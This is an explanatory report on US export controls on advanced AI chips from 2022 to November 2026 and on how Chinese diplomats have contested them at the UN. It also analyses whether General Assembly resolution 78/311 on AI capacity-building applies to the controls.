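# China's charge at the United Nations that US AI chip export controls are unilateral coercive measures

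## What are the US chip controls, and where at the UN can a state contest them?

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips, the processors powerful enough to train or run large AI models. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send such chips to China. Chinese diplomats have attacked these rules in several UN bodies since 2023, sometimes calling them "unilateral coercive measures". The term means economic measures that one state or group of states takes, without authority from the UN Security Council, to force another state to change its policy, though the UN has no agreed legal definition. Whether the chip rules fit this description depends a good deal on which goods they cover, whom they bind, and what the US government wants to achieve with them.

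### How a control works

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. Developers split this arithmetic among thousands of chips running in parallel, so how fast each chip calculates and fetches data from memory largely determines how long training takes and how much it costs. Running a finished model for many users takes similar hardware. A developer without the best chips can often use a larger number of weaker ones, but this takes more electricity, engineering and time. Chip controls therefore make advanced AI slower and more expensive to build, but don't necessarily prevent it.

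The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods and defines them by technical thresholds. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,840 (990 × 16). The strictest category of control starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

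Above the threshold, an exporter needs a licence to ship to certain destinations. The most important are Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", which are those under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau can still grant a licence for these destinations, but the outcome depends largely on whether it applies a "presumption of denial", under which it will normally refuse, or case-by-case review, which gives the applicant a real chance of approval.

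The controls depend on the buyer as well as the destination. The Bureau's Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only under licence, and a company can be listed for its own conduct, wherever it is.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so rules that covered only shipments from the United States would achieve little. The Bureau applies its controls to foreign-made goods through "foreign direct product rules". These rules subject a foreign-made chip to US export law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that relies on US equipment. A Taiwanese manufacturer may then need a US licence to supply a Chinese customer, even though neither company is American. The rules also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within one. China calls this reach "long-arm jurisdiction".

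### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau announced the first rules on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to its control list. It also required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and restricted the help Americans could give such factories. The Bureau would apply a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for multinationals' factories in China. It also extended its controls to more foreign-made goods, including those going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

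Buyers found they could get around the chip thresholds by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips that together did the work of a restricted one. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a test of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area), according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). At the same time, it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List.

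The package of 2 December 2024 dealt mainly with chip manufacturing. The law firm Thompson Hine counted new controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. The Bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The package added two foreign direct product rules and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

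The "AI Diffusion Rule" of 15 January 2025, from the final days of the Biden administration, would have gone much further. It set out a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls on the weights of certain AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Companies and US partners and allies protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did, though the text remained in the regulations until November 2026.

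Some sales to China then became possible again. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there and its competitor AMD could sell the similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau turned this into a rule on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

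To qualify for the easier review, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company seeking the H200 for its own data centre in a third country still faced a presumption of denial.

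### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau filed the newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which means that it applies while the Bureau is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. In line with a recent executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" for the technology that earlier rules called "artificial intelligence".

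Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau says this is because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips could be passed on to buyers who could not have obtained them directly. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Exporters can therefore supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but need one to supply a Malaysian competitor. The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

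The Bureau warned governments that it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and may consider consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

The other main change concerns renting chips. A Chinese developer that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one over the internet, in a data centre in a third country. The Bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule limits such rentals by controlling the chips inside the data centre. A party shipping or transferring the chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies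 with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At the H200's speed that is about 760 chips, which is little next to the clusters on which the largest models train. Several details make the control tighter than it looks at first:

- Data centres that share workloads through a network count as one, so an operator cannot simply spread a Chinese customer across several sites.
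- If a data centre takes on such customers later, after the chips have arrived, it needs a licence at that point.
- The usual allowance for foreign products with only a little US content does not apply, as Morrison Foerster point out.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

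The Bureau will review these applications case by case, and it has exempted commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies. It also made claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. In the same document, the Bureau narrowed the ways chip factories can show that a customer's design falls outside the controls, and formally repealed the diffusion rule.

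Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion" on 17 November. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained open afterwards. The Bureau has suspended a separate measure, the "50% Affiliates Rule", until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). That rule extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The November rule itself appears not to have been amended or suspended by early December 2026.

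### The purpose that the US government declares

In October 2022 the Bureau presented the controls as a way to "protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". It argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to "produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", to improve its military planning, and to "commit human rights abuses". Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, spoke of a state using this computing power to "monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens".

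The US made the military argument again for later controls. The subtitle of the Bureau's October 2023 announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites "National Security Concerns Posed by PRC Military Modernization". *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), released in December, says the new controls are meant to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips, because the chips could be used in "the next generation of advanced weapon systems" and in AI with military uses.

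In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security shifted the emphasis somewhat, citing the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". It set conditions partly to keep China's computing power from outgrowing what the United States has or can supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Staying ahead of a competitor is a broader goal than keeping chips out of weapons, and it lends more support to China's complaint that its industry is being suppressed.

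In November 2026 the Bureau returned to a security justification, warning of AI models that could support "military- and intelligence-related activities", from weapons development to cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the narrower aim of stopping companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing limits.

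Nearly all of these statements are about what China can build or obtain, but a few make demands on how a government should behave. The 2022 package included a policy under which Chinese companies could be added to the Entity List if their government kept blocking American checks on how they used US goods. The 2026 warning about tolerating evasion puts similar pressure on third countries.

### The UN bodies and the force of their texts

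No UN body has to approve a state's export controls. A government that objects to another state's controls can raise the matter in several forums, and what it can obtain varies widely among them.

The UN Charter gives the fifteen-member Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. All UN members agree in Article 25 to carry out its decisions, and Article 41 allows it to order economic sanctions. But a resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States is a permanent member, along with China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, so in practice it can block any resolution against its own chip rules. China can use a speech at the Council to put its position on the official record, but the speech creates no obligation for anyone else.

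Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's full meeting, the plenary, can discuss almost any matter within the scope of the UN Charter. The Assembly can bind members on the UN budget and some internal matters. Its other resolutions are recommendations, and a state does not break international law merely by disregarding one. But the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that Assembly resolutions can sometimes provide evidence of a rule of customary law, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption. Large numbers of opposing votes weaken that evidence.

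Many resolutions pass by consensus, without a vote. The China-led resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building (helping countries develop the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need for AI) passed this way in July 2024. Governments that join a consensus may still interpret the text differently, and delegations often put their own interpretation on record when they join.

Much of the Assembly's work goes through six main committees, in which every member state has a seat. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second deals with economic and development matters, including trade, finance and technology for poorer countries. Both hold debates each autumn, negotiate draft resolutions and vote on them. The drafts become Assembly resolutions only if the plenary adopts them, and it usually follows the committee's vote. Committee speeches have no more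 legal force than speeches in the Council. But the choice of committee affects the argument, because a chip control is naturally a question of security and the spread of weapons in the First Committee, while in the Second it is a question of which countries get to develop.

The UN General Assembly cannot issue a binding ruling on the chip controls. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. The Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion without American consent, but it would not be binding. In December 2022, China filed a formal trade complaint against the first chip rules at the World Trade Organization, which is not part of the UN.

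## What has China said, and in which UN body?

Chinese diplomats have complained about technology restrictions in several UN bodies, but the complaint varies considerably between them. In the Security Council, they say rich countries form clubs to hold others back, but they don't name the United States. In a written submission on economic coercion, they name the United States and its export controls, but don't mention chips. In the First Committee, they argue for a right to use technology peacefully. China has applied the term "unilateral coercive measures" to AI in a policy proposal it issued outside the UN.

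### Speeches in the Security Council

China was using much of this vocabulary before the chip rules existed. In May 2022, five months before the first of them, China's ambassador Zhang Jun told a Council debate on technology that certain governments had established "exclusive circles" and imposed "technology blockades", according to China Daily. A UN press summary also mentions the blockades. Zhang accused these governments of suppressing other countries' high-tech companies. Listeners at the time would have thought of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the United States had put on the Entity List in 2019. Chinese envoys who use the same words after October 2022 may or may not be referring to chips.

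Zhang raised the issue again on 18 July 2023, in the Council's first debate on AI, where he proposed five principles for governing the technology. Under the third, fairness, he argued that developing countries need equal access to AI products and services to close the gap with the North. He accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological development of others "under different pretexts", according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Under the fourth, openness, he opposed "exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection". The American delegate spoke next and did not respond to these remarks.

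Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, went further at a briefing on scientific developments on 21 October 2024. He accused "individual countries" of using national security as an excuse to "unscrupulously strangle other countries' high-tech businesses" (Fu, 2024, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). He said their real aim was to "consolidate their own technology monopoly and contain the development of other countries". He thought these divisions could do more harm to international peace than the technology's own risks.

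Fu did not name the United States in that speech either, but he came close when he attacked the "small yard and high fence". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had used almost the same phrase for the American policy of strictly guarding a small number of critical technologies, including advanced chips. Fu said the small yard had since become a "large yard with Iron Curtain".

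Fu next spoke on the subject on 19 December 2024, seventeen days after the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its package on chip manufacturing. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. Fu opposed "small cliques that target certain countries" and "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to the official English text of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). He argued that such barriers undermine the right of every country, especially developing countries, to use new technologies on an equal footing. He also argued that decoupling goes against the laws of the market and disrupts global supply chains.

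Fu did mention the United States in December, but in a friendlier context. He recalled that the two countries' presidents had just met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, named the Bureau and complained that it had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days earlier. Delegates could evidently put a particular US export measure on the Council's record.

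Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke for China at the UN Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), reports that he called on countries to "resolutely oppose unilateralism and protectionism". The summary makes the speech look milder than it was. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, Ma also rejected decoupling, cutting supply chains, building high fences around small yards and stretching the concept of national security. The transcript is unofficial and its exact wording is unreliable, but it is good evidence that he raised these points.

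The next day Ma spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum that the General Assembly had created a month earlier. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), he urged governments to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept" and to keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". He presented both demands as matters of international law, but did not identify any law that a government had broken.

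Fu had another opportunity on 24 November 2026, five days after the latest US chip rule took effect, when the Council held an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change. People's Daily Online's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) led with his call for responsible use. He said AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but warned that they could also escalate conflicts, and he asked all states to cooperate.

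### Why the English wording varies

Zhang and Fu gave their Council speeches in Chinese, so the English phrases depend on the translator. The Chinese mission's English text of Fu's October 2024 speech has "small groupings" and "small yard and high fence". The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported the same passage with "small circles" and "small yard and high wall". In the UN's record of his December speech, the corresponding phrases are "small cliques" and "small enclaves with high walls".

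These are probably versions of the same two Chinese slogans. The first is usually translated as "small circles", but the official record of December 2024 words it differently, so an exact search for that phrase would miss the passage. English readers would also have a harder time recognising Sullivan's policy in an enclave with walls than in a "small yard and high fence".

### The proposal of October 2023

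China most clearly links AI to coercive measures in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*. President Xi Jinping put the Initiative forward in October 2023, the same month the Bureau closed the loophole for smaller chips. In it, China declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

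China does not mention chips, export controls or the United States anywhere in the document, or explain what makes a restriction coercive. It is still reasonable to read the sentence as aimed at the US controls, because chips are part of any AI supply chain and those controls were the most prominent government restriction on it in 2023.

Chinese officials have since recommended the Initiative at the UN. Fu praised it in the Council in December 2024, as did Ma in September 2025, and the disarmament ambassador Shen Jian praised it in the First Committee a month later. All three said a good deal about fairness and cooperation, but none repeated the phrase about coercive measures or mentioned coercion.

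### The submission on economic coercion

China was much blunter in writing. In 2025, it contributed a three-page paper, *China's Views on Unilateral Economic Measures*, for a report by the Secretary-General. The General Assembly had called for the report in resolution 78/135, which came through the Second Committee and deals with economic measures used to coerce developing countries.

The paper names the US administration and accuses it of imposing excessive restrictions "in the name of national security". It lists export controls first, followed by several kinds of tariffs and trade investigations. It counts "55 illegal unilateral sanctions" in 2024 against more than 700 Chinese organisations and individuals, and gives the Entity List as one of the tools. China also rejects "long-arm jurisdiction" that has no basis in international law or authorisation from the Security Council.

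Neither chips nor AI appears in the paper. Chip companies are very likely among the 700, because the December 2024 package added so many names to the Entity List. But China gives no breakdown, and the paper is at least as much about tariffs.

Unlike the Council speeches, the paper gives a motive that fits the idea of coercion. China claims in it that states use unilateral measures to make their targets "cave in and change their policies". In the Council, Fu had described the aim as keeping a monopoly and holding others back. Coercion involves a demand that the target could meet to end the measures, and a government that wants to contain a rival may have no such demand. China does not say in the paper which of its policies the export controls are supposed to change.

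### The First Committee and peaceful uses

In the First Committee, China's argument starts from non-proliferation, the effort to stop weapons from spreading. Governments restrict exports of many goods that have both civilian and military uses so that buyers can't turn them into weapons. China says some governments restrict far more than this purpose requires, and that developing countries lose access to technology they need for peaceful purposes. The argument fits chips well because the United States defends its controls largely by citing military uses.

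China has pursued this charge through a recurring General Assembly resolution, "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". It first submitted the text in 2021, before the US chip rules existed.

Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, reminded the Committee in October 2025 that the Assembly had adopted the resolution three times, which he said urges the countries concerned to "lift undue export control measures". In a later passage about cybersecurity, he complained that "global supply chains are artificially severed". His remarks on AI came between these two passages and covered governance, military use and a new cooperation organisation that China wanted to set up. He did not connect export controls, supply chains and AI.

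Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, announced a fourth version on 8 October 2026. He told the Committee that international law gives every country an "inalienable right" to use science and technology peacefully, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reported that in the same speech he accused the United States by name of double standards on arms control and an obsession with "absolute strategic advantages". His examples were nuclear forces, missile defence and withdrawals from treaties. Chinese diplomats are willing to name the United States at the UN, so general politeness can't explain why they don't name it when they talk about technology clubs.

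The Committee adopted the draft on 31 October, Beijing time. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning welcomed the result in a statement carried by Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The Assembly's plenary then adopted it too, which Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun announced on 4 December, according to Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026). Guo said the number of votes in favour was high but gave no totals. The Committee decided by vote, so not every delegation was prepared to let the text through by consensus.

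Chinese officials have described what the resolution asks for in different ways, and the difference matters for chips:

- Shen's version in 2025 was that countries should lift "undue" export controls.
- Mao's version in November 2026 was that states should avoid restrictions inconsistent with their own international obligations.
- Guo's version in December 2026 was that it makes specific demands for removing undue restrictions.

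Mao's wording is the weakest of these. A state that considers its controls lawful could accept it and change nothing, and the dispute would then be about what its obligations are. "Undue" is also open to dispute, but it could cover a control that is lawful yet excessive. The Assembly did not, on any of these accounts, decide that the US chip controls are undue or unlawful.

### Statements made only in Beijing

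The most explicit attacks on the chip controls have come from ministries in Beijing. Answering a question at a regular press briefing on 17 November 2026, Guo called the new US rule "typical economic coercion". He also called it "long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of abusing export controls and suppressing China's high-tech industries, Xinhua reported.

China's commerce ministry responded the same day. Its spokesperson said the United States was disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson also asked for a return to consultation.

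At the UN, Chinese envoys talk mostly about developing countries that can't get the technology they need. On 17 November, both ministries instead spoke of China's trade with other countries and of damage to supply chains, and Guo also mentioned the rights of Chinese companies. Neither ministry described the rule as a wrong to developing countries, although the rule had just imposed licence requirements on Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, among others.

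Guo came closer to combining the two arguments on 4 December, when he welcomed the peaceful-uses resolution. He mentioned AI and the widening technology gap between North and South, then condemned abusing export controls and building a "technology iron curtain". But he was again speaking at a press briefing in Beijing, and he did not name chips or the United States.

### A charge in several pieces

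| Occasion | Blames the US by name? | Mentions export controls? | Mentions chips? | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, July 2023 | No | No | No | "exclusive small clubs" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 (outside the UN) | No | No | No | "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Security Council, October 2024 | No | No | No | "small yard and high fence" |
| Security Council, December 2024 | No | No | No | "discriminatory barriers" |
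| Submission under resolution 78/135, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | "illegal unilateral sanctions" |
| Security Council, September 2025 | No | No | No | "unilateralism and protectionism" |
| First Committee, October 2025 | No | Yes | No | "undue export control measures" |
| Ministries in Beijing, 17 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "typical economic coercion" |

China did not name the US chip controls and call them unilateral coercive measures in the same passage in any of these UN speeches and submissions. A delegate may have done so elsewhere, most plausibly in the Second Committee or the Human Rights Council, where coercive measures are a regular subject. If not, the charge has to be pieced together from several texts. The 2025 submission claims that US export controls are illegal and coercive, the Initiative claims that coercive measures disrupt the AI supply chain, and the Council speeches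 allege harm to developing countries.

This is a fair reconstruction of what China thinks, because it draws on official positions taken within about two years of each other, and Beijing's reaction to the November 2026 rule fits them closely. It is weaker as an account of what China has formally alleged at the UN. "Exclusive clubs" can mean groups that write rules for AI as well as groups that withhold chips, and Fu used "small cliques" in a sentence that also complained about a few countries imposing their rules on everyone else. Voting for the peaceful-uses resolution or applauding a speech against small circles does not mean a state agrees that a chip licence is a coercive measure.

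## What does resolution 78/311 commit states to, and do the chip controls breach it?

Resolution 78/311 is a General Assembly recommendation, so it does not oblige any state to sell chips or lift restrictions on them, and strictly speaking no government can breach it. China has a better case politically, because the United States sponsored the resolution, which asks for a "non-discriminatory business environment" in AI, while running export rules that treat buyers differently depending on where they are headquartered.

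### How the resolution came about

On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. China co-sponsored it, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described as a rare diplomatic victory for Washington. In May, China's UN mission announced that it was preparing its own resolution to help developing countries benefit from AI, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. A Xinhua story in China Daily (2024) reported that China held four rounds of consultations with member states, as well as bilateral talks.

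China and 27 other states put forward the draft on 25 June 2024. By the time the Assembly adopted it on 1 July, it had more than 140 sponsors. The UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists Russia, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States as sponsors, but not India. According to a China Daily report, *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (Zhang, 2024), the United States was a "last-minute addition". According to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*, Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said the Chinese text aligned with the vision his government had set out in March.

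The Xinhua story described "over 140 countries saying yes", and Hussain (2024) wrote in *Narrowing the Gap*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, that more than 140 countries had backed the resolution. That figure is the number of sponsors; the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

The draft of 25 June appears to be the earliest public version, so it is unclear whether China first proposed something stronger. It may have, since it had opposed "unilateral coercive measures" in its Global AI Governance Initiative eight months earlier. But China could just as well have left the term out from the start to get American support.

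### Fu Cong's complaint on the day of adoption

Within hours of the resolution's adoption, Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" but criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and called on the United States to lift them, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also used the resolution's wording against the United States, saying that US actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

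The Treasury's proposed rule was meant to limit American investment, not chip exports. ABC News ties Fu's remarks to that rule, whereas Zhang places them straight after a sentence about the export controls on AI chips, which makes it easy to assume Fu meant those. He may have had both in mind, because he spoke of sanctions "imposed by the US government" and the Treasury rule was still a proposal. Neither account has him mentioning chip export controls.

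### What the text says

The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Most of its fifteen numbered paragraphs are about training, finance, research cooperation and the work of UN agencies. It does not mention chips, export controls or unilateral coercive measures. These passages matter most for the dispute:

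- In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls upon member states to cooperate to "lift obstacles", including by expanding access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills.
- In paragraph 5, it encourages states to increase the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms".
- In paragraph 6, it asks the international community for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" at every stage in the life of an AI system that is safe, secure and trustworthy.
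- In the preamble, it says states should enjoy equal opportunities in AI "while respecting intellectual property rights".
- The preamble also warns that AI development and cooperation could suffer from "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter.
- Another preambular passage limits the resolution to the non-military domain.

News reports and official summaries gave paragraph 6 very different weight. China Daily mentioned the business environment in its opening sentence, while the UN's press release, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, left it out of its summary and concentrated on digital divides and investment. Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, quoted the phrase as a "free, open" environment, but the word in the resolution is "fair". "Free" would have suited China better because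 it suggests an absence of restrictions, while governments can argue that a restriction is fair.

### The case that the controls go against it

Paragraph 6 covers the whole life cycle of an AI system, which the preamble defines to include development, sale and procurement. A company can't develop a large model without processors. A government that decides who may buy the best processors based on where a company is headquartered is discriminating in the ordinary sense of the word. The November 2026 rule is probably the clearest example, because it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States.

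Paragraph 4 may help China more than paragraph 6 does. It addresses member states directly, and a licence requirement is an obstacle to infrastructure, one that a member state could lift on its own.

The phrase "mutually agreed terms" also helps China's case a little. Rich countries usually insist on it to make clear that nobody can force a company to hand over its technology. But Nvidia has wanted to sell to willing Chinese customers, and in such cases the US government stops a deal whose terms both parties accept.

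The preamble also reaffirms the 2030 Agenda, the UN's main development plan. The Agenda urges states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that impede development and are not in accordance with international law and the Charter. So the resolution refers indirectly to something close to unilateral coercive measures.

### The case that they do not

Both the Agenda and the preamble's passage on unlawful actions apply only to measures that violate international law. Neither identifies those measures, so China would have to show on other grounds that the chip controls are unlawful before it could use either against them.

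The United States can also point to the resolution's military exclusion. It defends the controls mainly by citing weapons, intelligence and surveillance, and the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This answer is only partly convincing, because the same chip can train a weapons system or a translation tool, and the rules also restrict sales to civilian companies. The answer became weaker in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American technological superiority.

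The sponsors' conduct suggests that they did not understand the resolution as a ban on export controls. The United States had restricted AI chip exports for almost 21 months when it became a sponsor. Japan and the Netherlands, which both restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, also sponsored the resolution. China knew about these restrictions when it welcomed the three countries' support.

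The controls appear inconsistent with the plain words of paragraph 6, but it is hard to find a commitment in the resolution that they violate. "Business environment" is a vague phrase, and the Assembly did not say when treating buyers differently becomes discrimination. This vagueness probably helped the text win so many sponsors. Bloomberg (2024) called the resolution "largely symbolic", which seems right for export controls.

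The current US government might not sponsor the same text. In 2025 the United States dissociated itself from an entire Assembly resolution, partly because the resolution reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, according to a United Nations meeting summary. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* finds that the second Trump administration seems to have moved away from earlier American support for international institutions in AI governance.

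### Russia's argument from the American text

China borrowed the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in paragraph 6 from paragraph 9 of the US-led resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). In that earlier paragraph, which opens with advice to private companies, the Assembly only "recognizes the need for increased collaboration" to provide such an environment. China turned this into a direct call to the international community.

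The Russian ambassador, Nebenzia, quoted the American version when he complained to the Security Council in December 2024 about the four blacklisted Russian companies. He said the team at one of them, the facial recognition company NtechLab, had beaten Google's developers in a competition run by the University of Washington. According to the Council's record, he asked how members liked "that type of fair and inclusive environment", suggesting that the United States had used security rules to get rid of a competitor.

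Nebenzia had a fair debating point against the government that led the resolution, but he treated the clause as a firmer promise than it is. NtechLab was also an awkward example, because in paragraph 5 of the same resolution the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Blinken had already told the meeting that repressive regimes were using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents, and the United States has blacklisted facial recognition companies on such grounds before.

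Nebenzia mentioned later in the speech that Russia had helped draft 78/311, but did not cite its stronger paragraph 6. Fu, who spoke after him, praised 78/311 and condemned "discriminatory barriers" without connecting the two.

### Are developing countries shut out?

Several groups of developing countries do face restrictions. About a third of the resolution's 28 original sponsors, including Cuba, Iran and Zimbabwe, were under a US arms embargo at the time and so fell into the most restricted group. In October 2023 the Bureau extended its licence requirements to more than 40 further countries, including Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The five countries that the November 2026 rule added had all sponsored the resolution, and Fu had presented it on behalf of three of them (Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore), among others.

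However, a licence requirement still allows the US to approve sales. In November 2025 the US government authorised one Saudi company and one Emirati company to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Both countries are rich and had courted Washington, so a poorer government might not do as well.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped sales to about 120 countries. Its standard allowance was about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 chips at the H200's speed. A single buyer could have imported about 1,700 such chips a year without a licence. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost about $50 million, excluding the building, networking and cooling. The full country allowance would cost about $1.5 billion and draw 35 megawatts for the chips alone. Few low-income countries could have come close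 to these limits, but the cap might have mattered for larger economies such as Brazil or Indonesia.

Most African countries are not on any of the restricted lists, yet they have very few AI chips. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries, most of them in the northern hemisphere, had data centres specialised for AI. The World Bank counts more than half a billion people in sub-Saharan Africa without electricity. In 2024, when Zambia agreed to co-lead a new UN group on AI with China, drought had cut its hydropower so severely that many households had no electricity for most of the day. Lifting the chip controls would not have relieved these shortages of chips, data centres and electricity.

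Developing countries mostly describe the problem in these terms. In a joint statement with China in January, the Group of 77 (2026), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, called the lack of "digital infrastructure connectivity and skills" a fundamental challenge. It asked for finance, training and technology transfer, and did not mention export controls. Algeria and Guyana raised the AI divide in the Security Council in December 2024, also without blaming export controls. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of private investment in AI, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

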